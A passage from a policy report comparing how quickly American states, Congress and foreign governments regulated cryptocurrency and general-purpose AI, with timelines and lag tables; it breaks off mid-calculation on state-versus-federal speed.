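New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, wrote the first American rule specifically for cryptocurrency. It announced an inquiry in August 2013, subpoenaed companies and held hearings in January 2014. Arnold & Porter's *New York State Proposes BitLicenses* (2014) says that the fall of Mt. Gox strengthened calls for regulation. By then, New York's inquiry was already six months old.

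The department proposed the rule on 17 July 2014. Until then, other states, including Texas, Washington and Hawaii, had published only advisories, clarifications and consumer warnings, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Becomes First State to Propose Virtual Currency Regulations* (2014). New York issued a second draft in February 2015 and the final text on 3 June. According to Pryor Cashman's *DFS Adopts BitLicense* (2015), the rule would take effect when the State Register published it, which happened on 24 June.

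That was 22 months after the inquiry began. California's utilities commission had taken nine months to write its ride-hailing rules. Both agencies used powers they already had, so the first state rule in each case did not have to wait for a legislature.

The BitLicense, created by the NYDFS's *Virtual Currencies* regulation, covers capital, the custody of customers' assets and inspections, which FinCEN's guidance did not. Companies had two rounds of comments, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) reported that most were disappointed with how little changed. Some people in the industry predicted that the rule would drive virtual currency businesses out of New York, and the exchange Kraken stopped serving New Yorkers in August 2015. Companies already operating had 45 days to apply, but the department took far longer to answer, and by early 2017 it had granted three licences.

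Few states followed New York in creating a dedicated licence for virtual currency. In 2015 legislators in North Carolina and Pennsylvania had bills to bring it under existing money transmission laws, according to Orrick. Louisiana passed a licensing law in 2020, California in 2023 and Illinois in 2025. Far fewer than 25 states have a dedicated licence, so the median state has not yet adopted one. New York's rule was still in force in June 2026, according to CryptoSlate.

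### Wyoming and the speed to permit

Some states were trying to attract the industry, and the dates of their responses measure regulatory delay, in which an old law keeps a business out, rather than lag. In 2015 the exchange Coinbase stopped serving Wyoming because regulators there, applying an old law, wanted it to hold dollars equal to the value of its customers' bitcoins.

Wyoming ended that delay in March 2018, when its legislature exempted virtual currency from the state's money-transmission law and declared that certain tokens were not securities. The next year it created a new kind of bank charter for companies that hold cryptocurrency. The 2018 laws came 110 months after Bitcoin's release, against 77 for New York's licence, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because New York was adding a requirement and Wyoming was removing one. California had removed an obstacle earlier,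 when it repealed an old ban on private money in 2014. Jones Day's *New York State Department of Financial Services Proposes Comprehensive Bitcoin Regulations* (2014) notes that businesses there could then accept virtual currencies as payment.

The federal government can limit a state's ability to attract an industry. In October 2020, Custodia, one of the new Wyoming banks, asked the Federal Reserve for the kind of account that banks use to move dollars. The Federal Reserve refused in January 2023.

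### Tax, commodities and securities

Other federal agencies also applied existing laws. In March 2014 the Internal Revenue Service declared that virtual currency was property for tax purposes, so anyone who spends a bitcoin that has risen in value owes tax on the gain. In September 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) settled a case against Coinflip, which ran an unregistered market in bitcoin options, and ruled that bitcoin was a commodity.

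As early as July 2013, the SEC charged a Texan with running a bitcoin Ponzi scheme. Its more important decision came in a July 2017 report, which concluded that tokens sold by the DAO, an investment fund run by software, were securities, like shares. The fund had raised about $150 million from the tokens, but the SEC took no action against its creators. That December it stopped a $15 million token sale by Munchee, a restaurant-review app.

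After these decisions, the tax authorities treated bitcoin as property, the CFTC treated it as a commodity and FinCEN treated it as a substitute for currency, while some other tokens were securities. The CFTC regulates futures and options, but its power over ordinary buying and selling is mostly limited to pursuing fraud and manipulation. No federal agency checked whether an exchange such as Coinbase could pay its customers.

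Federal policy made this way can also change without a vote in Congress. According to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), the SEC pursued the industry aggressively under President Biden and changed course radically under President Trump. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023, claiming it ran an unregistered securities exchange, and dropped the case in February 2025.

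### Congress: stablecoins, but not exchanges

Congress first imposed a duty specific to cryptocurrency in November 2021, when an infrastructure act required brokers to report their customers' sales to the tax authorities. The Treasury took until 2024 to finish the regulation, and reporting began with sales made from January 2025.

The GENIUS Act was the first federal statute devoted to regulating part of the cryptocurrency industry. It covers payment stablecoins, which are tokens that their issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually a dollar. A senator introduced the bill on 4 February 2025. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122, and President Trump signed it on 18 July (*The GENIUS Act of 2025* (2025)). The process took 164 days, which is quick for an act of Congress.

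But the Act was still not in force in early December 2026. U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) takes effect 18 months after signing or 120 days after regulators issue final rules, whichever comes first. The regulators missed a one-year deadline for those rules, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Races the Clock to Finish GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its final rule in October 2026. Because 120 days from then falls after the 18-month date, both the Act and the OCC's rule take effect on 18 January 2027.

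From that day only approved issuers may issue payment stablecoins in the United States, with some exceptions for foreign ones. The OCC's rule covers issuers' reserves, customers' right to redeem their coins, audits and inspections (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026)). Separate rules will cover money laundering and sanctions. The Act orders only a study of stablecoins backed solely by another token from the same issuer. TerraUSD relied largely on that design, and its collapse in May 2022 wiped out about $40 billion.

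The Act also limits the states. If the federal government has certified a state's stablecoin rules, an issuer licensed there can operate in other states without getting licences from them. States' other consumer protection laws still apply. New York, the leading American regulator of crypto companies for eleven years, will lose some of its power over stablecoins issued elsewhere.

The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act would address the larger gap, over exchanges and ordinary tokens. This market-structure bill, more than 600 pages long in the Senate version, would divide oversight between the SEC and the CFTC and give the CFTC the larger share. Critics told NPR that the industry wanted the CFTC, the smaller agency, in charge because it would regulate more lightly. Industry executives denied this.

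The House passed its version of the CLARITY Act in 2025 by 294 votes to 134, with support from 78 Democrats, according to EconoTimes (2026). The Senate Banking Committee approved the bill 15 to 9 after arguments over stablecoin interest and the Trump family's crypto businesses (Unchained's *CLARITY Act Clears Senate Banking Committee in Bipartisan 15-9 Vote*). On 15 September 2026, a motion to take up the bill in the Senate failed by 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed.

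Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. The bill expires on 3 January 2027 if the Senate has not passed it, and in mid-November *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) called passage unlikely. House Democrats are reportedly discussing a broader bill for the next Congress. The exchange FTX failed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, and four years later no federal statute covers how it held that money.

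### China, Japan and the European Union

China restricted bitcoin early but took almost eight more years to ban all cryptocurrency business. In December 2013, its central bank and four ministries barred banks and payment companies from dealing in bitcoins. Individuals could still trade at their own risk, and many did. Chinese exchanges later reported most of the world's bitcoin trading. In September 2017, China banned sales of new tokens and forced the exchanges to close, and in September 2021 it declared all cryptocurrency business illegal.

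In July 2014, seven months after China's notice, the European Banking Authority warned banks not to buy, hold or sell virtual currencies until regulators had developed safeguards, according to Jones Day. Unlike the Chinese notice, the warning was advisory.

Japan had the most direct reason to act, since Mt. Gox was based in Tokyo. Its parliament amended the Payment Services Act in May 2016. From April 2017, 38 months after Mt. Gox went bankrupt, exchanges had to register, check customers' identities and keep customers' assets separate from their own. The law let existing exchanges keep operating while their applications were pending. One of them, Coincheck, lost about $530 million of its customers' tokens to thieves in January 2018.

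The European Union regulated crypto in two steps. It first amended its money-laundering law, which applied only to listed types of firm, to add crypto exchanges. Member states had until January 2020 to apply the amendment. The European Commission then proposed a general regulation, Markets in Crypto-Assets (MiCA), in September 2020. MiCA's rules on stablecoins applied from June 2024. The rest, including those for exchanges and other service providers, applied across the Union from 30 December 2024, 51 months after the proposal.

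### Counting guidance, and counting only dedicated law

The first ranking counts as a response any official act that applied existing law to cryptocurrency or advised regulated firms about it. The first state response came in May 2013, when California's financial regulator sent a letter warning the Bitcoin Foundation, a non-profit that promoted the currency, that it might be an unlicensed money transmitter. Japan's first response came after Mt. Gox's bankruptcy, when the cabinet stated that banks could not deal in bitcoins.

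| Government | First response, guidance included | Date | Months from release | Months from alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | FinCEN's guidance | March 2013 | 50 | 21 |
| First state | California's warning letter | May 2013 | 52 | 23 |
| China | Notice to banks | December 2013 | 59 | 30 |
| Japan | Cabinet statement | March 2014 | 62 | 33 |
| European Union | Warning to banks | July 2014 | 66 | 37 |

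All five governments responded within 16 months of each other. If only dedicated, binding rules count, the spread grows to 133 months and the federal government drops from first place to last. China leads at 59 months, followed by New York at 77, Japan at 99, the European Union at 132 and the federal government at 192. China ranks first only if a ministerial notice counts as law. The notice is counted here because it created new duties for banks, while FinCEN applied existing ones.

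Both rankings compare different duties in different places. On money laundering, FinCEN required exchanges to register and report in 2013, Japan did in 2017 and the European Union in 2020, so the federal government was four to seven years ahead. On protecting customers' assets, New York acted in 2015, Japan in 2017 and the European Union in 2024, and the federal government still has no rule for exchanges. Guidance let the federal government move first where an existing law already had the right purpose, but it could not add a new purpose to that law. The early guidance may have made Congress feel less urgency about other rules for exchanges, though that is hard to test.

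The table below uses the usual measure again. It leaves out cities because states and the federal government license financial firms, and Wyoming because its 2018 laws removed duties.

| Level | First binding rule | In force | Months from release | Months from alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | New York's BitLicense | June 2015 | 77 | 48 |
| Median state, dedicated licence | Not reached | – | More than 214 | More than 185 |
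| Congress and federal agencies, tax reporting | Broker rules under the 2021 act | January 2025 | 192 | 163 |
| Congress, stablecoins | GENIUS Act | January 2027 (due) | 216 | 187 |
| Congress, exchanges | None | – | More than 214 | More than 185 |
| China | Notice barring banks | December 2013 | 59 | 30 |
| Japan | Amended Payment Services Act | April 2017 | 99 | 70 |
| European Union, money laundering | Amended directive | January 2020 | 132 | 103 |
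| European Union, general regulation | MiCA, stablecoin rules | June 2024 | 185 | 156 |

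## General-purpose AI: responses from 2022 to 2026

General-purpose AI is software that can handle many kinds of tasks, such as drafting letters, answering medical questions and fixing computer code. The release date used here is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public.

The lags below are counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, because ChatGPT made officials start writing rules. November 2021 is also a defensible starting date. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, an earlier text generator, that month, and almost anyone could then buy access. Counting from then would add a year to every lag, but GPT-3's customers were mostly software developers, and few legislators had heard of it.

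The alarm date is 30 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI cut off its Italian users the next day and restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. This was the first government action against ChatGPT, four months after its release, and it required no new rule because Italy relied on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The release and alarm dates both fall at the end of a month, so the counts below run from 1 December 2022 and 1 April 2023.

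### Utah, and what counts as a state AI law

Before ChatGPT existed, California had a narrow rule that, since July 2019, has banned using a bot that hides what it is in order to sell something or sway a vote. Utah passed the first broader law on how private companies use AI. Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) became public on 25 January 2024, the governor signed it on 13 March, and its duties began on 1 May, 97 days after it became public. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *Utah Enacts First AI-Focused Consumer Protection Legislation in US* (2024) that the European Parliament adopted the EU's AI Act on the day of the signing. The EU had been working on that act for almost three years.

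Utah could move quickly because its law required little of businesses. They had to tell customers they were dealing with AI only if the customers asked, though members of licensed professions, such as doctors, had to say so without being asked. A company also could not escape consumer protection law by blaming its chatbot for a false statement. *Utah Adopts New AI Disclosure Law* (2024) warned businesses that they had less than two months to prepare. A year later the legislature narrowed the disclosure duties.

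How quickly the median state acted depends almost entirely on what counts as an AI law. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 49 state AI laws passed in 2023 and 131 in 2024. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 31 states adopted some AI measure in 2024. In 2025, it found, every state considered AI bills and 38 states adopted about 100 measures. The median state had therefore adopted some AI measure within about two years of ChatGPT's release. But these totals include resolutions, study commissions, rules for state agencies and the deepfake laws already described. Only three states have passed laws on the safety of the most powerful models, so the median state has no such law.

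### Colorado: 37 days to pass a law, 31 months to start one

Colorado passed the most ambitious early AI law. Its sponsors introduced it on 10 April 2024, the House passed it 41 to 22 on 8 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill record, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The process took 37 days, less than many agencies allow for public comments on a draft rule.

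The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make or heavily influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that used them also had to assess each system's impact, review the system every year, tell people when it had helped make a decision about them, and let them appeal to a human where feasible. These duties were to begin on 1 February 2026.

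When Polis signed the act, he attached a statement expressing reservations about its effect on innovation and competition. KUNC (2026) reported that five other leading Colorado Democrats, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the act, had similar concerns and pressed the legislature to postpone it. A special session did so in August 2025, with a bill that Plural's *SB 25B-004* (2025) lists as introduced on 25 August and signed on 28 August. The purpose given in its title was to "increase transparency for algorithmic systems", but its effect was to move the act's start date to 30 June 2026.

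On 9 April 2026 xAI, the maker of Grok, sued to overturn the act, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by forcing developers to build the state's views on diversity into their products. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join xAI's side and added a claim that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. Rather than fight for the June start, Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines, because legislators seemed likely to rewrite the law. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred penalties for violations committed up to two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the act (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)).

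With two weeks left in their session, legislators had not introduced a bill. They introduced one on 1 May, the Senate passed it 34 to 1, the House passed it 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Those 13 days followed months of negotiation. Polis had convened a working group of companies and consumer advocates after the postponement, and the group published its proposal in March, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

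The replacement drops the duty to prevent discrimination and most of the related paperwork. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), companies must tell people when an automated tool is involved in an important decision. People who are turned down have the right to a plain explanation within 30 days, and may correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before suing.

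These duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A further delay looks unlikely because the new statute removed the provisions xAI mainly challenged. Many of xAI's claims are moot, according to the National Law Review.

Even the 1 January date leaves Weiser little time to adopt the detailed rules that must be in place by then. His office filed a draft on 11 August and promised a revision by 23 September, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The revision came out on 6 October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Weiser's office kept the date and offered only to focus on "egregious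 and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), in the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that such a promise is not binding. On 20 November the date still stood, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, described the 2024 act as "never implemented".

Colorado was the second state to pass a broad AI law, 17 months after ChatGPT's release, but the law's requirements will not take effect until 49 months after the release. The lobbying and the lawsuit do not explain the whole gap, because the 2024 act itself allowed more than 20 months for preparation. Two postponements added 11 months. Legislators had passed a demanding law and left the difficult parts until later, and opponents used the time to fight it. In the meantime, existing civil rights law still banned discrimination in hiring and lending.

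### Governors who said no

Colorado's experience affected other states. In March 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar bill on high-risk AI systems. Texas legislators began with a bill much like Colorado's but passed one that mainly prohibits building AI for a few harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide or intentional discrimination. The Texas law took effect in January 2026, five months before Colorado's act was then due to take effect.

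The best-known veto was of California's SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophes such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

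Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed SB 53, another bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, to report serious incidents within 15 days, and not to punish employees who raise concerns. It omits SB 1047's strictest provisions, including audits and a ban on releasing dangerous models. The veto also delayed California's rules by about a year, since most of SB 1047 would have applied from January 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

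New York followed a similar course without a veto. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislative leaders agreed to bring it close to California's law. The agreement cut the maximum fine to $3 million, removed the ban, and moved the effective date from 90 days after signing to 1 January 2027. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

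### Illinois and the return of the audit

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. The bill was introduced in January 2025 as an amendment to a law on predatory loans. In May 2026 the Senate replaced the whole text with the AI provisions, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. The Senate passed the new version on 21 May and the House followed by 29 May. Measuring from the bill's introduction would give a misleading 17 months, because the AI text went through both chambers in about a week.

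Like the California law, the Illinois act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the act's timetable. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate such a model in Illinois. All developers of such models must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. Annual independent audits and the duty to publish a safety framework start on 1 January 2028.

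Illinois is the first American state to require audits of these companies. California's legislature had voted for audits starting in 2026, but the veto and the later negotiations delayed the first compulsory audit by two years.

The three laws may affect AI developers well beyond their own states. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). A developer can hardly train a separate model for each state, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three have set a de facto national standard. Illinois also barred its cities from regulating the subject, as Texas had done with ride-hailing. A developer that follows an equivalent federal regime will also meet the Illinois requirements if that regime includes independent audits, but no such regime exists yet.

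States have moved faster on a narrower danger, chatbots that act as companions. A Florida mother sued Character.AI in October 2024 over her son's suicide. Thirteen months after the lawsuit, in November 2025, New York's law requiring companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts took effect. California's took effect in January 2026. Colorado's will take effect in January 2027 and will also require companies to estimate users' ages.

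### Presidents, and what an order can do

President Biden issued the first major federal response, an executive order, on 30 October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release. Most of the order told agencies to write guidelines and reports. It also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, to make companies report on the training and safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The states later adopted the same threshold. In January 2024, three months before Utah's duties began, the White House announced that the Commerce Department was already compelling these reports.

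The reporting requirement in President Biden's order relied on existing law. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent regulation in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. In the last week of Biden's term, Commerce had also issued a rule restricting exports of AI chips and the most powerful models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would not enforce it.

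On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, because an executive order alone cannot preempt them. The order named Colorado's act as an example of excessive regulation. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg links the order to the department's intervention in the xAI case 134 days later, its first against a state AI law. The intervention added to the pressure on Colorado, but legislators there had already been trying to weaken the act for two years.

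The quickest federal action came in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its existing powers over exports to make Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its next model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article on the law and national security website Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

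No legislature could have taken a product off the market that fast. The export-control action required no bill, hearing or public comment, and the department could end it just as easily. But it applied to only one company and set no standard that other developers could follow. If companies come to treat the 30 days as compulsory, AI models will face a regulatory delay similar to the one drones faced, without a published rule like Part 107 to end it.

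### Congress and the attempts to stop the states

Congress has passed no general AI law, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images. Dozens of AI bills were pending in the House and Senate in September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The bills that came closest to passing would have limited the states' power to regulate AI.

In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. Republican senators rewrote it to deny some federal broadband money to states that regulated AI. Two of them negotiated a five-year version, but the compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill. Trump signed his December order soon afterwards.

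Many of the 99 senators who voted against the ban on state AI laws supported preemption in principle, but would not accept it without federal rules to replace those laws. The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026, and the drafts that followed paired preemption with federal duties.

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI framework that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

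The proposed federal ban would apply to state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That wording suggests it would cover the California, New York and Illinois laws, which regulate the companies that build the models. Colorado's new law mostly regulates businesses that use automated tools to make decisions, so much of it might survive. But courts would find it hard to separate rules on development from rules on use, because Colorado also requires the tools' developers to document them.

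Senate negotiators were working on a stricter bill. In September, Reuters reported a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would in effect write into law a power that Commerce had improvised in June.

Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. The New York, Illinois and Colorado laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Like the CLARITY Act, any AI bill still pending in Congress on 3 January will lapse. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections, although they think the new Democratic Congress could produce a federal standard.

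### China, the European Union and South Korea

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The final rules, the *Interim Measures*, took effect on 15 August. They require companies that offer chatbots to the public to use lawfully obtained training data, label some of their output and keep out content that the state prohibits. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. The final rules were milder than the draft, which would have made companies guarantee that training data were true and accurate.

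Eight months is the shortest lag for any rule written with chatbots in mind, but China's rule took effect slightly before chatbots were open to the Chinese public. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, and Chinese companies mostly waited for the government, limiting their own chatbots to invited users or business customers. The search company Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, two weeks after the measures began.

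The European Union started first and has not finished. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI by use, banning a few practices and classing others, such as software that screens job applicants, as high-risk. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they have no particular use. The Council, which represents national governments, added a provision on general-purpose systems in December 2022, and the Parliament added fuller duties for such models in June 2023. The two institutions reached a deal that December, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

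The EU AI Act takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI began in February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models have had to publish summaries of their training data and follow a copyright policy, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission could not fine them until August 2026. The duties for high-risk AI systems were also due that month, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and in 2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants will not face the act's main requirements until more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

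The EU and Colorado tried to regulate largely the same decisions, and both postponed their rules after companies complained that they could not be ready. The EU has kept the substance of its high-risk duties so far, while Colorado dropped most of its own. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI took effect much faster than its high-risk duties, even though legislators added them to the AI Act later.

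South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, three weeks after California's SB 53. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and must manage the risks of "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care and lending. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The table leaves out cities. New York City has regulated hiring software since 2023, but its council passed that law a year before ChatGPT came out. The table also leaves out Biden's reporting requirement, the export rule and the action against Anthropic, because they applied existing law or never fully took effect. Dates after December 2026 are those set in current law.

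| Level | First binding rule | In force | Months from release | Months from alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | Utah's disclosure law | May 2024 | 17 | 13 |
| First state, most powerful models | California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 37 | 33 |
| New York, most powerful models | RAISE Act | January 2027 (due) | 49 | 45 |
| Illinois, most powerful models | SB 315, disclosure and incident reports | January 2027 (due) | 49 | 45 |
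| Illinois, audits | SB 315 | January 2028 (due) | 61 | 57 |
| Colorado, automated decisions | Replacement for the 2024 act | January 2027 (due) | 49 | 45 |
| Median state, most powerful models | Not reached | – | More than 48 | More than 44 |
| Federal agencies | None | – | More than 48 | More than 44 |
| Congress | None | – | More than 48 | More than 44 |
| China | Interim measures | August 2023 | 8 | 4 |
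| European Union, bans | AI Act | February 2025 | 26 | 22 |
| European Union, general-purpose models | AI Act | August 2025 | 32 | 28 |
| European Union, high-risk uses | AI Act | December 2027 (due) | 60 | 56 |
| South Korea | General AI law | January 2026 | 37 | 33 |

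## Do states move faster than Washington?

Supporters of state AI laws often argue that states act sooner than Congress. J.B. Branch, a lawyer who works on AI policy for Public Citizen, wrote in a 2026 newspaper column that states are "closer to the public, faster to respond". Branch's examples were consumer protection, car safety and labour law. In a longer version, which Gulf Today printed in April, Branch added that there is no serious evidence that state regulation hurts innovation.

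Many opponents don't dispute that states are quick. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objects that state laws conflict, and he wants one national standard. He said on 1 December 2026 that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, does question the states' speed. It argues that AI changes so quickly that new rules soon become obsolete, whether a state or Congress writes them, and that states often lack the technical staff to enforce them.

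"Faster" could mean that the first state acts before Congress, that the median state does, that most Americans get protection sooner, or that states take less time to turn a bill into law.

### The six cases side by side

The table gives the months from each technology's release to the first binding rule at each level of government. A dash means the case section gives no date for that level.

| Technology | First city | First state | Median state | Federal agency | Congress | First foreign government |
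|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing | 42–53 | 38 | 54–65 | None, over 190 | None, over 190 | – |
| Drones | At most 87 | 31–42 | At least 37 | 60–71 | 14–25 | Before release (Australia) |
| Deepfakes | – | 18 | At most 84 | None, over 105 | 88 | 24 (China) |
| Facial recognition | 101 | −26 | None, over 191 | None, over 191 | None, over 191 | 89 (European Union) |
| Cryptocurrency | – | 77 | None, over 214 | 192 | 192 | 59 (China) |
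| General-purpose AI | – | 17 | None, over 48 | None, over 48 | None, over 48 | 8 (China) |

A state acted before Congress in five of the six cases. The exception is drones, but Congress's 2012 act put duties on the FAA, not on drone operators.

The states' lead shrinks if "Washington" includes federal agencies that apply existing law. Before the first state rule in the table took effect, FinCEN was requiring reports from companies on cryptocurrency, and the Commerce Department was requiring them on the largest AI models.

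The median state has a weaker record against Congress. It was clearly ahead on ride-hailing and on election deepfakes, which Congress has not regulated. On intimate deepfakes, it acted at least four months before Congress, after a wait of up to seven years. It is behind on cryptocurrency, because Congress has imposed tax reporting and most states have no dedicated licence. Neither the median state nor Congress has limited police use of facial recognition or regulated the most powerful AI models. For drones, the median state's date is too uncertain to compare.

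### How many people a law covers

The number of states with a law is a poor guide to how many people are protected, because state populations vary widely. Texas and California, two of the first states with deepfake laws, had about a fifth of the American population at the 2020 census. The nine largest states had just over half, so most Americans could have a state law long before the median state acted, or long after if the large states acted last.

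A federal rule applies nationwide at once. In January 2025, 32 states had laws on sexual deepfakes, some of which protected only children. Four months later the TAKE IT DOWN Act extended protection nationwide, including to adults in states that had protected only minors. FinCEN's guidance applied to cryptocurrency exchanges across the country, whereas New York's licence applied only to companies doing business with New Yorkers.

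State laws can also protect people outside the state. Branch argues that large companies build their products to meet the strictest major state standard and sell the same product everywhere, as many did after California passed its Consumer Privacy Act. The Cato Institute calls this the "Sacramento Effect" and considers it a problem because California's choices affect people who had no vote on them.

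State laws' influence beyond their borders should be strongest for AI models, where three states with about 22% of the population have in effect set a national standard. It is much weaker for laws on conduct. For example, a Montana law requiring police to get a warrant for facial recognition does not protect someone arrested in Ohio.

Companies can also respond to a state's rules by leaving, as Kraken did in New York. Schruers expects small firms to leave more often, since they can least afford to comply with several sets of rules.

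### From bill to law

Colorado passed its 2024 AI act in 37 days and the replacement in 13. Utah's AI bill went from publication to signature in 48 days. Congress took 164 days over the GENIUS Act, which was quick by its standards. Colorado could have gone faster still, since its constitution allows a bill to pass in as little as three days, according to LegiSource's *How many days does it take to pass a bill?*

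These are a few well-known bills that passed. Broader data on timing are incomplete. Rogers (2014) found that 15 to 40 days in committee was normal in most states, but excluded bills that never left committee. In California, where legislative sessions last two years, some bills take nearly 100 weeks to reach a final vote, according to Plural Policy.

Data on how many bills pass are easier to find than data on how quickly they pass. Quorum, which analyses legislation for companies, calculated that over a decade Congress enacted about 5.5% of its bills and states about 26%. LexisNexis' *Why State Legislative Passage Rates Vary* (2020) put the state average at about 20% over two years, with wide variation between states. Both companies serve clients who need to follow state bills, so they have some interest in showing that state bills matter. The totals also mix routine bills with controversial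 ones, and Congress often combines several proposals into one large act that counts only once.

States passed AI bills less often than those averages suggest. The Cato Institute cites a count of more than 600 state AI bills in 2024, of which fewer than 100 became law. But a state bill probably has a better chance of passing than a federal one, and a state that decides to pass a law can usually do so in weeks.

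But a short process helps only when the legislature is meeting. Steptoe, a law firm, counts 46 states in session in 2026. The Texas legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, so a problem that arises there in the summer of 2025 may have to wait until January 2027. New state laws also usually take effect 60 or 90 days after enactment or after the session ends, though the wait can be much longer, as with Colorado's AI act.

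### Fifty chances against one

The first state will usually beat Congress even if no state is faster than Congress, simply because there are fifty states. Suppose that every state and Congress each have a 5% chance of regulating a new technology in any given year, and that none of them affects the others. The chance that a particular state does nothing in a year is 0.95. The chance that all fifty do nothing is 0.95^50, or about 8%. So some state acts within the first year with probability

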